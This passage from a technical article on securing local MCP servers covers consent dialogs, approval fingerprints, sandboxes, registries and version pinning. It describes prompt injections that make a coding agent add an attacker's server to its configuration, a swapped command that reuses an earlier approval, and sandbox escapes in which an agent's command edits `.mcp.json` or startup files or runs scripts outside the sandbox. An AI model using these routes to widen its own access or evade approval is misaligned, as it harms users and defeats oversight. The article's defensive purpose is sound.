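| Windsurf: agent edits the configuration | No, if launchers are on the list | Stopped if the agent can't edit the list | No | Stopped if the agent can't approve manifests |
| mcp-remote: command in a login address | No | No | No | No |

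The table includes the last row because OX's remedies apply only to the function that launches servers. The mcp-remote flaw was in the code that opened a browser, so mcp-remote would have passed even a perfect launch check, and the check would not have applied to anything it did afterward.

### What SEP-1024 requires

Desktop applications can't rely on a fixed list, so they mostly ask the user. The rules for asking come from SEP-1024, a proposal that is now final in the MCP standards process. *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025), as the proposal is titled, addresses one-click installation, in which a link or button on a web page fills in the configuration entry for the user. Some clients ran the command in such a link without showing it to anyone. Visual Studio Code and Cursor already had a dialog, and SEP-1024 made one compulsory for every client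 that offers one-click installation.

Before running the command, the client must show the user its exact, complete text, including all arguments, and warn that the operation may be dangerous. The user must approve by a deliberate act, such as pressing a button, and must be able to cancel. The client must not continue without approval.

Without the rule against truncation, an attacker could begin a long command with a familiar package name and put the harmful argument past the point where the dialog cuts off the text. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* also recommends, but does not require, that clients highlight suspicious patterns such as `sudo` (which runs a command with administrator rights) and warn about commands that touch sensitive places such as the folder with a user's SSH keys.

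These measures work best on commands that look suspicious. For the notes database, the dialog would show the full command, `npx -y @example/notes-database` and a file path. Nothing in it looks alarming, but it only names the package, and the user hasn't seen the code inside that will run.

Many users won't read the whole command before approving it. The remaining risks Delimarsky lists include users who approve malicious commands despite the warning, commands that look legitimate, and clients that implement the dialog badly. According to the proposal, people also get used to running anything labelled "MCP server". It gives no figures for how often they approve commands without reading them, or for how many attacks the dialog would prevent. The dialog's value probably varies a lot between users. A programmer who expected a notes database and sees a command that deletes files will stop. Somebody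 following a tutorial has already decided to approve the command and doesn't know what it should look like.

Anthropic's reply about file changes treats the user's approval as the safeguard, but a user who doesn't know what an edit contains can't make much of a decision about it.

### Where the consent rule doesn't apply

SEP-1024 covers only new, one-click installations. Servers that users had already set up continue to work without a dialog. The lack of a dialog matters little for users who type an entry into the configuration file by hand, since they have at least seen the command. Users who add a server in other ways know much less about what it will run.

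An agent may write the configuration entry itself. Cantina describes a Cursor advisory, GHSA-4cxx-hrm3-49rm, about a prompt injection that led the agent to add an MCP server to the configuration, after which the attacker's command could run. Cursor responded by requiring approval before the agent could write to such files. This resembles Anthropic's safeguard for file changes, and it is weaker than the SEP-1024 dialog unless the host treats these files specially. A coding assistant may ask to edit dozens of files in an afternoon, and if the request for `mcp.json` looks like the others, the user has no warning that accepting it will start a program.

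The entry may also come with a project, since Visual Studio Code and Cursor both read MCP entries from a file in the project folder. Anyone who can change the repository can therefore propose a launch command to everyone who opens it. Those users haven't clicked an installation link, and many won't know that the project contains an MCP configuration. A host can ask for the user's approval before starting a server from a repository, as Cursor does, but SEP-1024 doesn't require this.

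A consent dialog can be useless in a web application such as Langflow, where the visitor who submits a command is also the person who would see the dialog. An attacker would approve their own command. The company whose machine runs the command needs a restriction that visitors can't lift, such as allowing only complete commands on a list or disabling stdio.

### Tying approval to the exact command

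Even a careful user can end up running a command they never saw if the host doesn't tie each approval to a specific command. Cursor had this vulnerability (CVE-2025-54136). It asked for approval when a project first introduced an MCP server, but didn't ask again if the command behind that server changed.

An attacker with write access to a shared repository could therefore start with something harmless:

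```json
{ "mcpServers": {
    "build-info": { "command": "echo", "args": ["ready"] } } }
```

A colleague opens the project, reads the entry and reasonably approves it. Later the attacker keeps the name `build-info` but replaces the command. When the colleague next downloads the project's changes and opens Cursor, the new command runs without a prompt. It can run again each time the project opens, so one approval gives the attacker lasting access. Cursor's developers fixed this in version 1.3, which asks for approval again when the entry changes.

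Hirschberg suggests modeling MCP on direnv, a tool that sets environment variables when a programmer enters a project folder. It reads them from `.envrc`, a shell script that can do anything the user can. direnv does not run the file until the user types `direnv allow`. It then stores a hash, a short value calculated from the file's contents. If anyone edits the file, the hash no longer matches and the user must approve it again. Hirschberg rates this the strongest of the six protections the article compares.

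An MCP host could do the same with a server's entry:

```python
fingerprint = sha256(encode([entry.command, entry.args,
                             entry.env, entry.folder]))
if fingerprint not in approved:
    ask_user(entry)      # show the full entry and what has changed
```

The calculation deliberately leaves out the name, which has no effect on what runs. It must include the environment variables because they can change a program's behaviour as much as its arguments can. As a result, a user who replaces an API key will get a new prompt for the same server, and each unnecessary prompt makes people a little more likely to approve the next one without looking. Showing only what has changed would help, because users can check "The API key is different" in a second and can easily spot a new program name.

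The fingerprint covers only the text of the entry. The tutorial's weather server runs `npx tsx src/index.ts`, so an attacker who can edit the repository could change `src/index.ts` without changing the entry, and the hash would still match. If the entry names a package without a version, the package's publisher can change the code without access to the user's computer. A host could also include the source file in the hash, but the server's author would then get a prompt after every edit.

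MCP has no general rule on this yet. The question is within the scope of the project's security interest group, including whether a change after approval should count as a new version, require a new approval or be a security event, according to Model Context Protocol. A host that adopts fingerprints will have to store them where the agent can't write. Otherwise a prompt injection that adds a launch command to one file could add the matching approval to another.

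## What a sandbox prevents and what it does not

A consent dialog or an allowlist affects only whether a command starts. Once the program is running, it can do whatever the user's account allows. A sandbox limits what the running program can reach, so it can still help when a user approves a malicious package or when a non-malicious server has a bug.

The Model Context Protocol's security guidance recommends that clients run launch commands in a sandbox with minimal default privileges. It also recommends letting users grant more access, such as to one folder or one network address, when a server needs it. Clients don't have to do this, and few popular clients do it by default.

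### What a sandbox can limit

Most sandboxes have separate rules for reading and writing files, and the rules for writing are usually much stricter. According to Anthropic, a command in Claude Code's sandbox can write only to the working directory, a temporary folder and any directories the user adds. But it can read almost the whole computer, including files that hold credentials, unless the user blocks them. Cursor has a similar default for reading. Cursor's *Run Modes* gives a date of 1 October 2026 for a stricter option that asks before the agent reads anything outside the project. With these defaults, sandboxed commands can read a user's private documents, which people probably don't expect when they hear the word "sandbox".

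On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox gives the command a separate network with no connection to the real one. Traffic can leave only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards it to permitted host names. By default, the proxy checks the host name but does not decrypt requests. If a user permits `github.com`, the proxy can't distinguish an upload to the user's repository from one to an attacker's.

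A sandbox can also restrict system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system's kernel. On Linux, seccomp blocks chosen calls. Claude Code has an optional seccomp filter that blocks Unix sockets, which are channels between programs on the same machine. These sockets are a risk because the program at the other end may be outside the sandbox. In WSL2, the Linux environment inside Windows, a command without this filter can use a socket to have Windows start a program outside the sandbox.

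Child processes inherit their parent's sandbox limits, so a server can't escape just by starting another process. It may still be able to get a program outside the sandbox, such as Docker, to act for it if it can reach Docker's control socket.

Credentials need their own rules, because a program may need to use a key without needing to see it. Claude Code can remove chosen environment variables from a command, or mask them. With masking, the command receives a placeholder, and the proxy replaces it with the real key when the command sends it to a permitted host. The placeholder is useless to anyone who steals it, but a malicious command can still use the real key through the proxy while it runs, for example to delete a repository. Masking requires the proxy to decrypt the traffic, which it doesn't do by default.

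### Operating-system rules, containers and virtual machines

The main kinds of sandbox differ in how much they share with the host, here meaning the user's computer, not the AI application.

| Kind | What the server shares with the computer | What separates it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operating-system rules | The kernel, the installed programs and every file the rules leave open | Checks that the kernel makes on each access |
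| Container | The kernel, and any folder, socket or credential the user passes in | Its own view of files, processes and network |
| Virtual machine | The physical hardware, and any folder or credential the user passes in | Its own kernel |

On macOS, the host usually sandboxes a process with Seatbelt, which is built into the operating system. The host writes a profile listing what the process may do, and the kernel applies it to that process and everything it starts. On Linux, developers combine several mechanisms. Landlock restricts which files a process can use, and bubblewrap gives the process a reduced view of the computer that shows only chosen folders. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, uses bubblewrap with seccomp, according to the company's *Agent approvals & security*.

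*Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, by Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland, describes four options that Cursor's developers compared for macOS. Apple's App Sandbox would have required Cursor to sign every program an agent might run, including programs the agent had written or altered. Containers would have limited users to Linux programs, and virtual machines started too slowly and used too much memory. That left Seatbelt, which Apple deprecated in 2016 but Chrome still uses.

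Their reasons apply to an agent that runs hundreds of short commands. A local MCP server starts once and may run all day, so a few seconds of startup matter much less, and many servers run well on Linux. Containers therefore suit servers better than shell commands. Stopping a container also ends every process inside it, including helper processes that can survive an ordinary shutdown.

A program in a container, or one restricted by operating-system rules, uses the same kernel as the computer it runs on, so a flaw in that kernel can let it escape. A program in a virtual machine would have to break out through the software that runs the machine, which gives it much less to attack. (Docker Desktop on macOS and Windows already runs its containers inside a Linux virtual machine, so they share that machine's kernel.) A server in a virtual machine can still delete the files in any folder that the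 user has mounted with write access.

### Limits before the launch

Since a local server runs code before it answers its first message, limits that arrive after the launch are too late.

```python
# Too late: the program is already running
process = start(entry.command, entry.args)
apply_limits(process)

# In time: the program starts inside the limits
limits = build_limits(entry)
process = start_inside(limits, entry.command, entry.args)
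```

On Linux, `start_inside` would typically create a small process that restricts itself and then replaces itself with the server program. A process can add Landlock and seccomp rules to itself but can't remove them, so the server never runs without them.

The limits have to apply to every launch. If a host sandboxes the session's process but not the extra one that the TypeScript SDK may start for a version probe, the server's startup code runs once without protection. The same goes for restarts after a crash. A simple way to cover all of them is to put the sandbox into the launch command itself. Anthropic publishes its sandbox runtime as a separate program, `srt`, and Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* notes that it can wrap a single MCP server:

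```json
"team-notes": {
  "command": "srt",
  "args": ["npx", "-y", "@example/notes-database@2.1.0",
           "/home/ana/notes/notes.db"]
}
```

Any client that runs this entry starts the runtime first, whether it is probing, connecting or restarting.

When a sandboxed tool server is launched with `npx`, the launcher has to contact the package registry and write to its cache, although the server itself may need neither kind of access. If the user grants that access to the whole launch, the server keeps it afterwards. It is better to install the package beforehand and have the launch command run the installed copy. OpenAI makes a similar separation between setup and running the agent in the cloud version of Codex. The setup phase has network access and the user's secrets, and then the agent runs with the secrets removed and, by default, offline.

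If a required sandbox component is missing, Claude Code by default runs shell commands without a sandbox, though the `failIfUnavailable` setting makes it exit instead. The separate runtime is stricter. It starts without a settings file but blocks the network and nearly all writes, and it does not start if the file is invalid.

### A stolen key under four sets of limits

Suppose a malicious release of the notes server is written to read the user's private SSH key, upload it to the attacker's website and exit with an error. The file limits, where they apply, stop the server from reading the `.ssh` folder or writing outside the notes folder. The network limits allow connections only to `api.example.com`, an online service the server uses.

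| Limits | Can it read the key? | Can it reach the attacker's site? | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Yes | Yes | The attacker has the key |
| Files only | No | Yes | The key is safe, but other readable files may be gone |
| Network only | Yes | No | The upload fails, but the server may have left a copy or a trap on the computer |
| Both | No | No | The key is safe and the upload fails |

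In all four cases the client reports the same closed connection. The user can't tell from the error whether to replace the key.

The "files only" result depends on whether the sandbox limits file reads. If it limits only writes, as several products do by default, the server reads the key and sends it, just as it would with no sandbox.

If the sandbox limits only network access, the server could copy the key into a project file, which would expose the key if the user published the project. It could also add a line to a shell startup file that would send the key the next time the user opened a terminal outside the sandbox. Claude Code has a setting that turns off file limits but keeps network limits, and Anthropic warns that a command can use such writes to widen its own access later.

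Even with both limits, the server can send anything it can read to `api.example.com`. This is harmless if the service keeps the data private, but an attacker with an account there may be able to collect it. Cursor's default network allowlist for sandboxed commands includes `github.com` and every address under `googleapis.com`, where almost anyone can rent storage. Allowing many reputable hosts makes it easier to install packages but gives fairly weak protection against data theft. Blocking access to the key is more reliable than trying to block every host it could be sent to.

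### Which hosts sandbox local servers

Many hosts now advertise a sandbox, but it usually covers the shell commands the model runs, not the MCP servers the host starts.

| Host | Local MCP servers | What its sandbox covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | Run with the user's full access | Shell commands, if the user turns it on |
| Codex | Run outside the sandbox | Shell commands, by default |
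| VS Code | Sandboxed only if the user opts in for each server; not on Windows | The servers the user has opted in |
| Cursor | No sandbox in its documentation; an allowlist or a classifier checks tool calls | Shell commands, by default in the recommended mode |
| Docker Sandboxes | Run on the user's computer, outside the sandbox | The agent |

A script that Claude runs through Claude Code's sandboxed shell can't write to the user's home folder, but the same script can if an MCP entry starts it. To cover both cases, a user has to run all of Claude Code inside the sandbox runtime, a container, or a virtual machine. The code editor Zed similarly limits its sandbox to the agent's terminal and web-fetching tools, and warns that the sandbox is weaker on Windows under some conditions.

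Docker Sandboxes is the easiest of these to misread, because the agent runs in a small virtual machine while its local stdio servers run on the host, as Docker's *MCP gateway* states. The agent reaches these servers through a gateway and can attach only those the user has registered. A server whose registered command starts a container gets ordinary Docker isolation, while one started with `npx` gets none. The MCP Toolkit in Docker Desktop is a separate product that runs local servers from Docker's catalogue in containers.

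Codex relies on approvals for MCP tools. It always asks for approval before calling a tool that its server has labelled destructive, but a malicious server can omit the label, and approval comes too late to stop anything the server did at startup. *Codex CLI MCP Sandbox-State Metadata* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that a server can also ask for Codex's current sandbox policy, which Codex then attaches to tool calls. The server has to apply the policy itself.

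Vaughan's example server applies the policy by checking whether a file's path begins with the name of a permitted folder. That check is easy to get wrong. If the permitted folder is `/home/ana/notes`, the path `/home/ana/notes-private/diary.txt` begins with the same characters and passes. A safer design passes the policy to Codex's own sandbox program and runs the work inside that sandbox. Navigara's *Michael Bolin*, a log of one developer's changes to Codex, includes a test of this design from around October 2026. The sandboxed process could write in the project but could not overwrite a file outside it. This design would help a trustworthy server respect the user's settings, but a malicious server can ignore the policy.

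VS Code is the only one of the five with a built-in switch for sandboxing individual servers, and its documentation is inconsistent about what the switch does. According to one page, a sandboxed server can reach only the files and domains the user permits. However, VS Code's *MCP configuration reference* lists a setting for denying reads but none for allowing them, and its example explicitly blocks the `.ssh` folder. A sandboxed server can therefore apparently read most files. The first page also gives an example with the permissions at the top level of the file, where, according to the reference, VS Code ignores them. Someone who copied it would end up with a server that has too little access, which is safer than too much.

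When a user sandboxes a server, VS Code also stops asking for confirmation of its tool calls. The sandbox protects the user against the server's code, but removing confirmation takes away a check on the model's mistakes. This is reasonable for a tool that changes files in one folder, but much less reasonable for one that sends email or deletes records in an online service, because the sandbox permits the connection and doesn't restrict what the server does with it.

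### Disposable file systems and snapshots

File limits prevent some changes. Disposable file systems and snapshots let the user throw changes away afterwards.

A disposable file system usually has two layers. The lower one holds the original files, which the server can read but not alter. When the server changes a file, the system stores the new version in the upper layer, and the server reads that version from then on. After a failure, the host deletes the upper layer. After a success, the host has to copy the changes back and needs a rule for files that the user has edited in the meantime.

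A snapshot records a disk's state at one moment so that the user can return to it. If a failed launch has converted the notes database to a new format, the user can restore the old database from a snapshot taken just before the launch and run the old release again. The host has to stop all of the server's processes before the restore, or one of them may write to the restored files.

Deleting a container or virtual machine removes only what is inside it. Docker's `--rm` option deletes a container's own files when the container stops, but not files in a folder that the user mounted from the computer. The notes database would have to be in such a folder to be useful, so any changes to it would remain. Discarding a whole virtual machine is more thorough because it also removes any scheduled job or altered startup file inside it.

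Neither method can take back data that the server has already sent. In the example of the stolen key, restoring a snapshot would make the computer look untouched while the attacker still had a working key. Restoring would also delete possible evidence of what happened, so it is better to save the logs first.

Restoring a snapshot can even cause an action to be repeated. If a server emails a colleague, records the idempotency key in its database and then crashes, restoring a snapshot taken before the email erases the key, and a retry sends the email again. Records of actions that affect anything outside the computer should therefore be kept where a restore won't overwrite them.

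### Costs and compatibility

Betts and colleagues report that sandboxed agents in Cursor stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones, because they need approval only to go beyond the sandbox's limits. About a third of requests on supported platforms ran in the sandbox at the time. This is the best published figure, but it is a company's measurement of its own product and shows convenience rather than security. Fewer prompts may still help security indirectly by making careless approvals less likely.

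The slowest part of Cursor's sandbox on Linux is finding the files the user has told the agent to ignore and replacing them with unreadable copies. Betts and colleagues don't report timings for this step or for the virtual machines they rejected. Agents also wasted effort by repeatedly running blocked commands. Cursor's developers fixed much of that by telling the agent which limit had caused the failure. When an MCP server fails in a sandbox, its developer gets no such explanation, often sees only "permission denied" or a closed connection, and may turn the sandbox off as the quickest fix.

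Network limits cause the most trouble for servers. In Claude Code's sandbox, programs can reach the network only through a proxy, which most database drivers don't support, so these drivers can't connect even to a host the user has permitted. A server for a remote database, one of the most common kinds, may therefore need a different network arrangement, such as a container with firewall rules.

Ubuntu 24.04 and later restrict a kernel feature that bubblewrap needs. Anthropic's instructions exempt only bubblewrap from the restriction. This is preferable to the command suggested in OpenAI's *Sandbox*, which lifts the restriction for every program on the machine. Sandboxes also tend to fail inside containers, which often block the same kernel features. In that case, OpenAI advises letting the container provide the isolation and turning off Codex's own sandbox, but a malicious project can then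 steal anything in the container, including the user's Codex credentials.

### Escapes and their fixes

Some programs escape a sandbox through kernel flaws, but many escapes are simpler. The developers calculate the limits incorrectly, or the program leaves something behind that later runs without the sandbox's limits.

Codex had a flaw of the first kind in 2025 (CVE-2025-59532). The model could influence which folder Codex treated as the workspace, and therefore where commands could write. Version 0.39.0 bases the limit on the folder where the user started the session. Anthropic's runtime had another such flaw (CVE-2025-66479). An empty list of permitted domains should have blocked all network access, but the runtime didn't enforce the limit properly until version 0.0.16. Docker Desktop had a flaw the same year (CVE-2025-9074) that let any Linux container reach the interface that controls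 Docker and start more containers through it. Version 4.44.3 fixed it.

Hosts prevent delayed escapes by blocking writes to files that they will later load or run. Claude Code's sandbox protects `.mcp.json`, shell startup files and Git hooks, among others, even inside folders where the command can otherwise write. Without this rule, a sandboxed command could add an MCP server to the configuration, and Claude Code would start it outside the sandbox. On Linux, however, Anthropic's separate runtime lists the protected files when it starts, so the protection doesn't cover a repository that the program creates afterwards. Anthropic advises users to review what an unattended session created.

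Other ways out of the sandbox are deliberate. When a command fails in Claude Code's sandbox, Claude may ask to run it again outside. Users can forbid this, but before version 2.1.285 a project's settings could override their choice, so a newly downloaded repository could re-enable it. Users can also exempt particular commands from the sandbox. Anthropic warns against exempting an interpreter such as Python, because Claude could write a script inside the sandbox and then run it outside.

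### Access for each server

The usual argument for leaving MCP servers outside the sandbox is that useful servers need access that a sandbox blocks. People install these servers to reach databases, issue trackers, messaging systems and notes.

But no server needs everything that the user's account can reach. The notes server needs one folder and one online service. In VS Code's format, with the package already installed, the entry could be:

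```json
{
  "servers": {
    "team-notes": {
      "type": "stdio",
      "command": "node",
      "args": ["/opt/notes-database/server.js",
               "/home/ana/notes/notes.db"],
      "sandboxEnabled": true,
      "sandbox": {
        "filesystem": {
          "allowWrite": ["/home/ana/notes"],
          "denyRead": ["/home/ana/.ssh", "/home/ana/.aws"]
        },
        "network": { "allowedDomains": ["api.example.com"] }
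      }
    }
  }
}
```

The entry grants access to the whole notes folder because SQLite writes temporary files next to its database. A second server for email would get a different entry, with the mail service's address and no access to the notes. If either server turned malicious, it could misuse its own access, but it couldn't alter the other's files.

Permissions like these work well for servers with a narrow job. They work less well for a server that controls a web browser, which is the example VS Code's *Extending agents with MCP servers* gives when recommending sandboxing. Restricting the browser to a few sites makes it much less useful, but a browser that can visit any site can also upload to any site. The file limits still help, because they reduce what the browser could upload.

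Somebody also has to write the sandbox's rules, and most users don't know which files and addresses a server needs. The server's author knows, and could supply a suggested list for the user to approve. A malicious author would ask for too much, but "this notes server will be able to read your SSH keys" is a much easier warning to understand than a line of `npx` arguments.

A server with no access to private data can still use the computer's processor and network to mine cryptocurrency or relay traffic, as OX Security pointed out. Limits on processor time, memory and running time reduce what an attacker can take. Network limits also help, since a relay has to reach its destinations and a miner has to report its results to get paid. For a company that lets strangers submit launch commands, these limits also keep the computing bill down. A laptop owner is more likely to notice a loud fan and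 a drained battery than a higher bill.

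## Registries, signatures and pinned versions

A sandbox limits the damage a bad server can do, but it doesn't help anyone avoid installing one. Most people find servers through a registry, where a listing might indicate who published a package, whether the file is the one the publisher released, whether it came from the source code on display, or whether it is safe to run. Signatures, hashes and provenance can verify the first three, but not whether the package is safe, which is what most users care about.

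### What each check proves

Changing a single character of a file completely changes its hash. To check a download, the client calculates the file's hash and compares it with the hash in the listing. If they match, the file is the one the listing describes. An attacker who can replace the file and edit the listing can make the hashes match.

A signature connects a file to a person or company. The publisher signs the file's hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Nobody can forge the signature without the private key. But the user still has to know whose key it is, since an attacker can sign malware with their own key.

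Provenance is a signed record of who built a package and from what source. A build service fetches one exact version of the source code, builds the package, calculates the package's hash, and signs a statement that contains the source version and the hash. This catches a publisher who shows clean source code but ships something else.

In simplified form, a client that used all three would do this:

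```python
h = sha256(file)

if h != listing.sha256:                              # hash
    stop("not the listed file")
if not valid(listing.signature, h, publisher_key):   # signature
    stop("the publisher did not sign this")
record = open_signed(listing.provenance, build_service_key)
if record.file_hash != h or record.source != expected_source:
    stop("not built from the stated source")         # provenance

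start(file)       # nothing above looked at what the code does
```

If the source code contains a line that steals passwords, an uncompromised build service will build the code as written and sign the record, and all the checks will pass.

Somebody has to read or test the code to find that line, and automatic scanners have done this poorly so far. *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts* (Schipper, 2026) cites a July study that ran existing scanners on a large collection of MCP servers. The scanners rated 96.89% of the servers as risky, and the researchers judged these signals unreliable. Schipper's own scanner puts 63% of servers in its lowest risk band. A warning that applies to nearly every server doesn't help users choose between them. A low risk score may only mean that nobody has read the source.

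### OX Security's registry test

For the study it published in April 2026, OX Security submitted a harmless server, standing in for a malicious one, to 11 registries. *The MCP Supply Chain Risk* reports that nine accepted it "with no review" and only GitHub's managed registry blocked it. The summary doesn't name the nine or explain what happened at the eleventh.

Acceptance meant that the server was listed in the catalogue, not that anyone installed it. Using a harmless server was responsible, but it makes the result harder to interpret, because a reviewer who found nothing dangerous could reasonably have approved it. The more serious finding is that there was no reviewer. GitHub's refusal is encouraging, but a single blocked submission doesn't show how its registry would handle a server that is harmless for its first few releases and then becomes malicious.

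*Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) reported before OX did that registries lacked a vetted submission process and that attackers could hijack servers as a result.

There is little sign that the registries have changed much since. In *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), an October article that OX contributed to The Hacker News, Moshe Siman Tov Bustan again reports "no guardrails and no review", this time after an analysis of 15,465 servers in five registries. However, the article's figures describe where remote servers are hosted, and OX doesn't report submitting a second trial server, so the article is fairly weak evidence about what the original nine registries do now. After a separate study, the security company Corelight told registries and maintainers about servers whose dependencies could change without notice, and a company that runs an exchange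 for AI agents then began to check submissions for this.

In April, OX Security advised people to install only from verified sources such as GitHub's registry. That registry is easy to confuse with the official MCP Registry, which GitHub also backs but which works very differently.

### How the official MCP Registry checks names

The official MCP Registry, still in preview, holds no server code. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, it stores metadata that points to packages on npm, PyPI, Docker Hub and similar services. An entry for the notes database could contain this:

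```json
{
  "name": "com.example/notes-database",
  "version": "2.1.0",
  "packages": [ {
    "registryType": "npm",
    "identifier": "@example/notes-database",
    "version": "2.1.0",
    "transport": { "type": "stdio" }
  } ]
}
```

The registry verifies the part of the name before the slash. A publisher who logs in through GitHub as `alice` can use names that begin with `io.github.alice/`. To use `com.example/`, a publisher has to prove control of the domain `example.com`. They create a key pair, put the public key in the domain's DNS settings or in a file on its website, and sign the login with the private key. The registry checks the signature against the public key at the domain.

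Only an organisation's owners can now publish servers under its GitHub name. Previously, any member could publish or overwrite servers under that name, according to Model Context Protocol.

The registry also checks that the package names its registry entry. An npm package must contain the server's registry name in its `mcpName` field, and a PyPI package must include it in its README. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Supported Package Types* lists the equivalent for each kind of package. Without this rule, anyone could list somebody else's package under their own server name.

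These checks establish who controls an account or a domain, but not whether the account belongs to the company whose product the server connects to. An impostor can't publish under a company's verified domain, but can publish under a personal GitHub account and put the name of the company's product in the second half of the server's name. Users therefore have to check the first half, and even that can mislead if a domain changes hands. OX's October analysis found six server addresses on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year. Whoever buys a domain could presumably also pass the DNS check for its name.

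Many publishers have no verified company identity. The security company Island scanned 33,563 published servers and found that 92% of packages with an identifiable owner had no match to a GitHub-verified organisation. Island calls GitHub verification "a weak proxy at best", since it confirms control of a domain but involves no review of the code.

The official registry leaves security scanning to the underlying package registries and to the marketplaces that copy its entries. Its maintainers can remove a malicious server by hand. Hosts aren't meant to read the registry directly, and marketplaces are advised to fetch new entries about once an hour, so a removed server may stay visible elsewhere for a while.

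### Docker, MCP bundles and Windows

Docker's catalogue marks servers as either Docker-built or community-built. For the Docker-built servers, Docker controls the whole build and supplies signatures, provenance, a list of components and continuous scanning for known vulnerabilities. Docker doesn't control how developers build the community-built servers.

Docker also ties each catalogue entry to a commit, one exact state of the source code, and rejects entries without one. Version labels in Git are less reliable, because a developer can delete one and recreate it on different code. A commit's identifier is calculated from its contents, so a review of that commit remains valid. A user can look up the commit in a downloaded image (the packaged file that a container starts from) and check the image's signature with a separate tool.

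Docker's MCP Gateway, which sits between the host and the servers, can check an image's signature at launch, before using the image. Docker presents this check as one of several features that users can plug in, so it is worth confirming that it is on.

An MCP bundle is a single ZIP file that contains a manifest, the server's code and the packages it depends on. Anthropic developed the format for Claude's desktop applications and later handed it to the MCP project, according to Model Context Protocol (2025). Because the dependencies are inside the file, one hash covers all of them, which isn't possible with an `npx` entry.

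The official registry requires publishers of bundles to supply a hash of the file. MCP clients check the file against this hash before installation, but the registry doesn't. The hash protects against someone who later replaces the file at the download address, but not against a malicious publisher, who supplies both the hash and the address.

Signing a bundle is an optional last step, according to NuGet's page for *Mcpb.Cli 0.3.5*, one of the bundle tools. The tool allows self-signed certificates and has a separate command for verifying signatures. A self-signed certificate doesn't prove who the publisher is, because the publisher issued it themselves.

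AI agents on Windows can find the servers installed on a computer through an on-device registry. The registry relies on package identity, which an application gets from MSIX, Microsoft's signed package format. According to Microsoft, when a user installs an application packaged this way, Windows registers its server automatically. Administrators can control which agents use which servers. A bundle installed directly has no package identity, so Windows keeps it out of the registry unless the user turns on a setting called "Reduce protections for agent connectors". Such a bundle also can't run in Windows' contained session for agents.

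| Route | Check at installation | Check at launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Docker's catalogue | Users can verify the signature and commit themselves | The gateway can verify the signature |
| MCP bundle from the official registry | The client compares the hash; signatures are optional | No documented check |
| Windows' on-device registry | Windows normally checks the MSIX package's signature | Uncertain |

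The last entry is uncertain because Glama (2025) published the main description of a launch check in July, before the preview came out. In that description, a Windows proxy confirms that code signatures match before it lets a server run.

A check at installation can't detect changes that another program makes to the installed files later. A check at launch can, but the benefit is modest on an ordinary laptop because malware that can alter an installed server can usually also edit the host's configuration file and add its own server.

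### Pinned versions that still change

If an `npx` or `uvx` entry doesn't specify a version, the command the user approved may later run different code, and a stored fingerprint of the entry will still match.

Pinning means naming an exact version. These three commands start the same server with different amounts of control:

```text
npx -y @example/notes-database
    whichever release the launcher picks

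npx -y @example/notes-database@2.1.0
    one release, but the packages it depends on can change

node /opt/notes-database/server.js
    the files already on the disk
```

Pinning an MCP server's version can still leave its dependencies free to change. Zorz (2026), in *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*, reports on an administrator's workstation in Corelight's lab, where every server entry named an exact release or commit. In five weeks, one server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies, although its own version number never changed. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the cryptography library and the MCP SDK.

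One community server's project had published a lock file, which records the exact version and hash of every dependency. `uvx` didn't use the lock file and chose about 60 packages afresh from PyPI whenever it rebuilt the server's environment. The assistant started one server 162 times in a week. Most of those launches reused a cached copy, but the cache contained 19 builds of the same release.

The servers' broad access made this more serious. In one week they connected over 1,600 times to the workstation's 11 management systems, including the firewall, and a malicious dependency would have run with the same credentials. Corelight then reviewed 35 MCP servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab, and the recommended instructions for 23 of them left dependencies open in this way.

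To keep five servers from changing, Corelight pinned each to a commit, installed it once from a lock file with hashes, turned off update checks and launched the installed program directly. The assistants started the five servers 457 times over the next two weeks, and the list of installed packages matched the original each time. According to Semgrep's *The best free, open-source supply-chain security tool?* (2026), a lock file also helps a company work out after an attack which of its systems had the bad version and when.

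### The postmark-mcp update

In September 2025, somebody published an npm package called `postmark-mcp`, which let AI applications send email through the service Postmark. The first 15 versions worked normally. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent the attacker a blind copy (BCC) of every email, including any password reset links.

Postmark was not involved with the package and had not published its MCP server on npm. According to Koi, the security company that discovered the backdoor, the attacker had copied the code from Postmark's official GitHub repository and published it under the same name.

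A verified name would have helped here, because the attacker could not have proved control of Postmark's domain. The other checks would not have stopped the attack. The file was what its publisher had released, so its hash would have matched, and a signature made with the attacker's own key would have been valid. Provenance would have correctly linked the package to the attacker's source code. A network sandbox probably wouldn't have stopped the theft either, because the copies left through Postmark's own mail service, which the server had to reach to work.

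Koi describes developers recommending the tool to their teams and using it daily. But ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September, which leaves about two days for that trust to build. A long list of past versions evidently takes little effort to produce.

Pinning 1.0.15 would have kept users on clean code, but anyone who first installed the package on 18 September and pinned the latest version would have locked in the backdoored one.

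### The Git server fix

Pinning a version also blocks security fixes. The MCP project's own Git server has a `--repository` option meant to restrict it to one repository. On 28 October 2026, an advisory disclosed that a folder containing a crafted `.git` file could make the server read and change a different repository. Version 2026.10.28 fixes the flaw (rulestack, 2026, *A nested .git file let the Git MCP server out*), but users whose configuration entry named an earlier version remained exposed until someone edited the entry.

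This was at least the third fix to the same boundary in under a year. Version 2025.12.18 made the server check that paths were inside the permitted repository (OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1623*), and version 2026.1.14 stopped one of the server's tools from adding files from outside the repository (OSV's *GHSA-vjqx-cfc4-9h6v* (2026)). Anyone still pinned to the November 2025 release lacks all three fixes.

The configuration in the server's README uses `uvx` without a version, which doesn't guarantee that the user gets the fix, because `uvx` may reuse a cached copy from before it. The user may then be running an old version without knowing which one. A newer release can also be less safe than an older one. A related advisory for the project's file server concerns a fault introduced in a later release, so pinning an older version could have been safer there.

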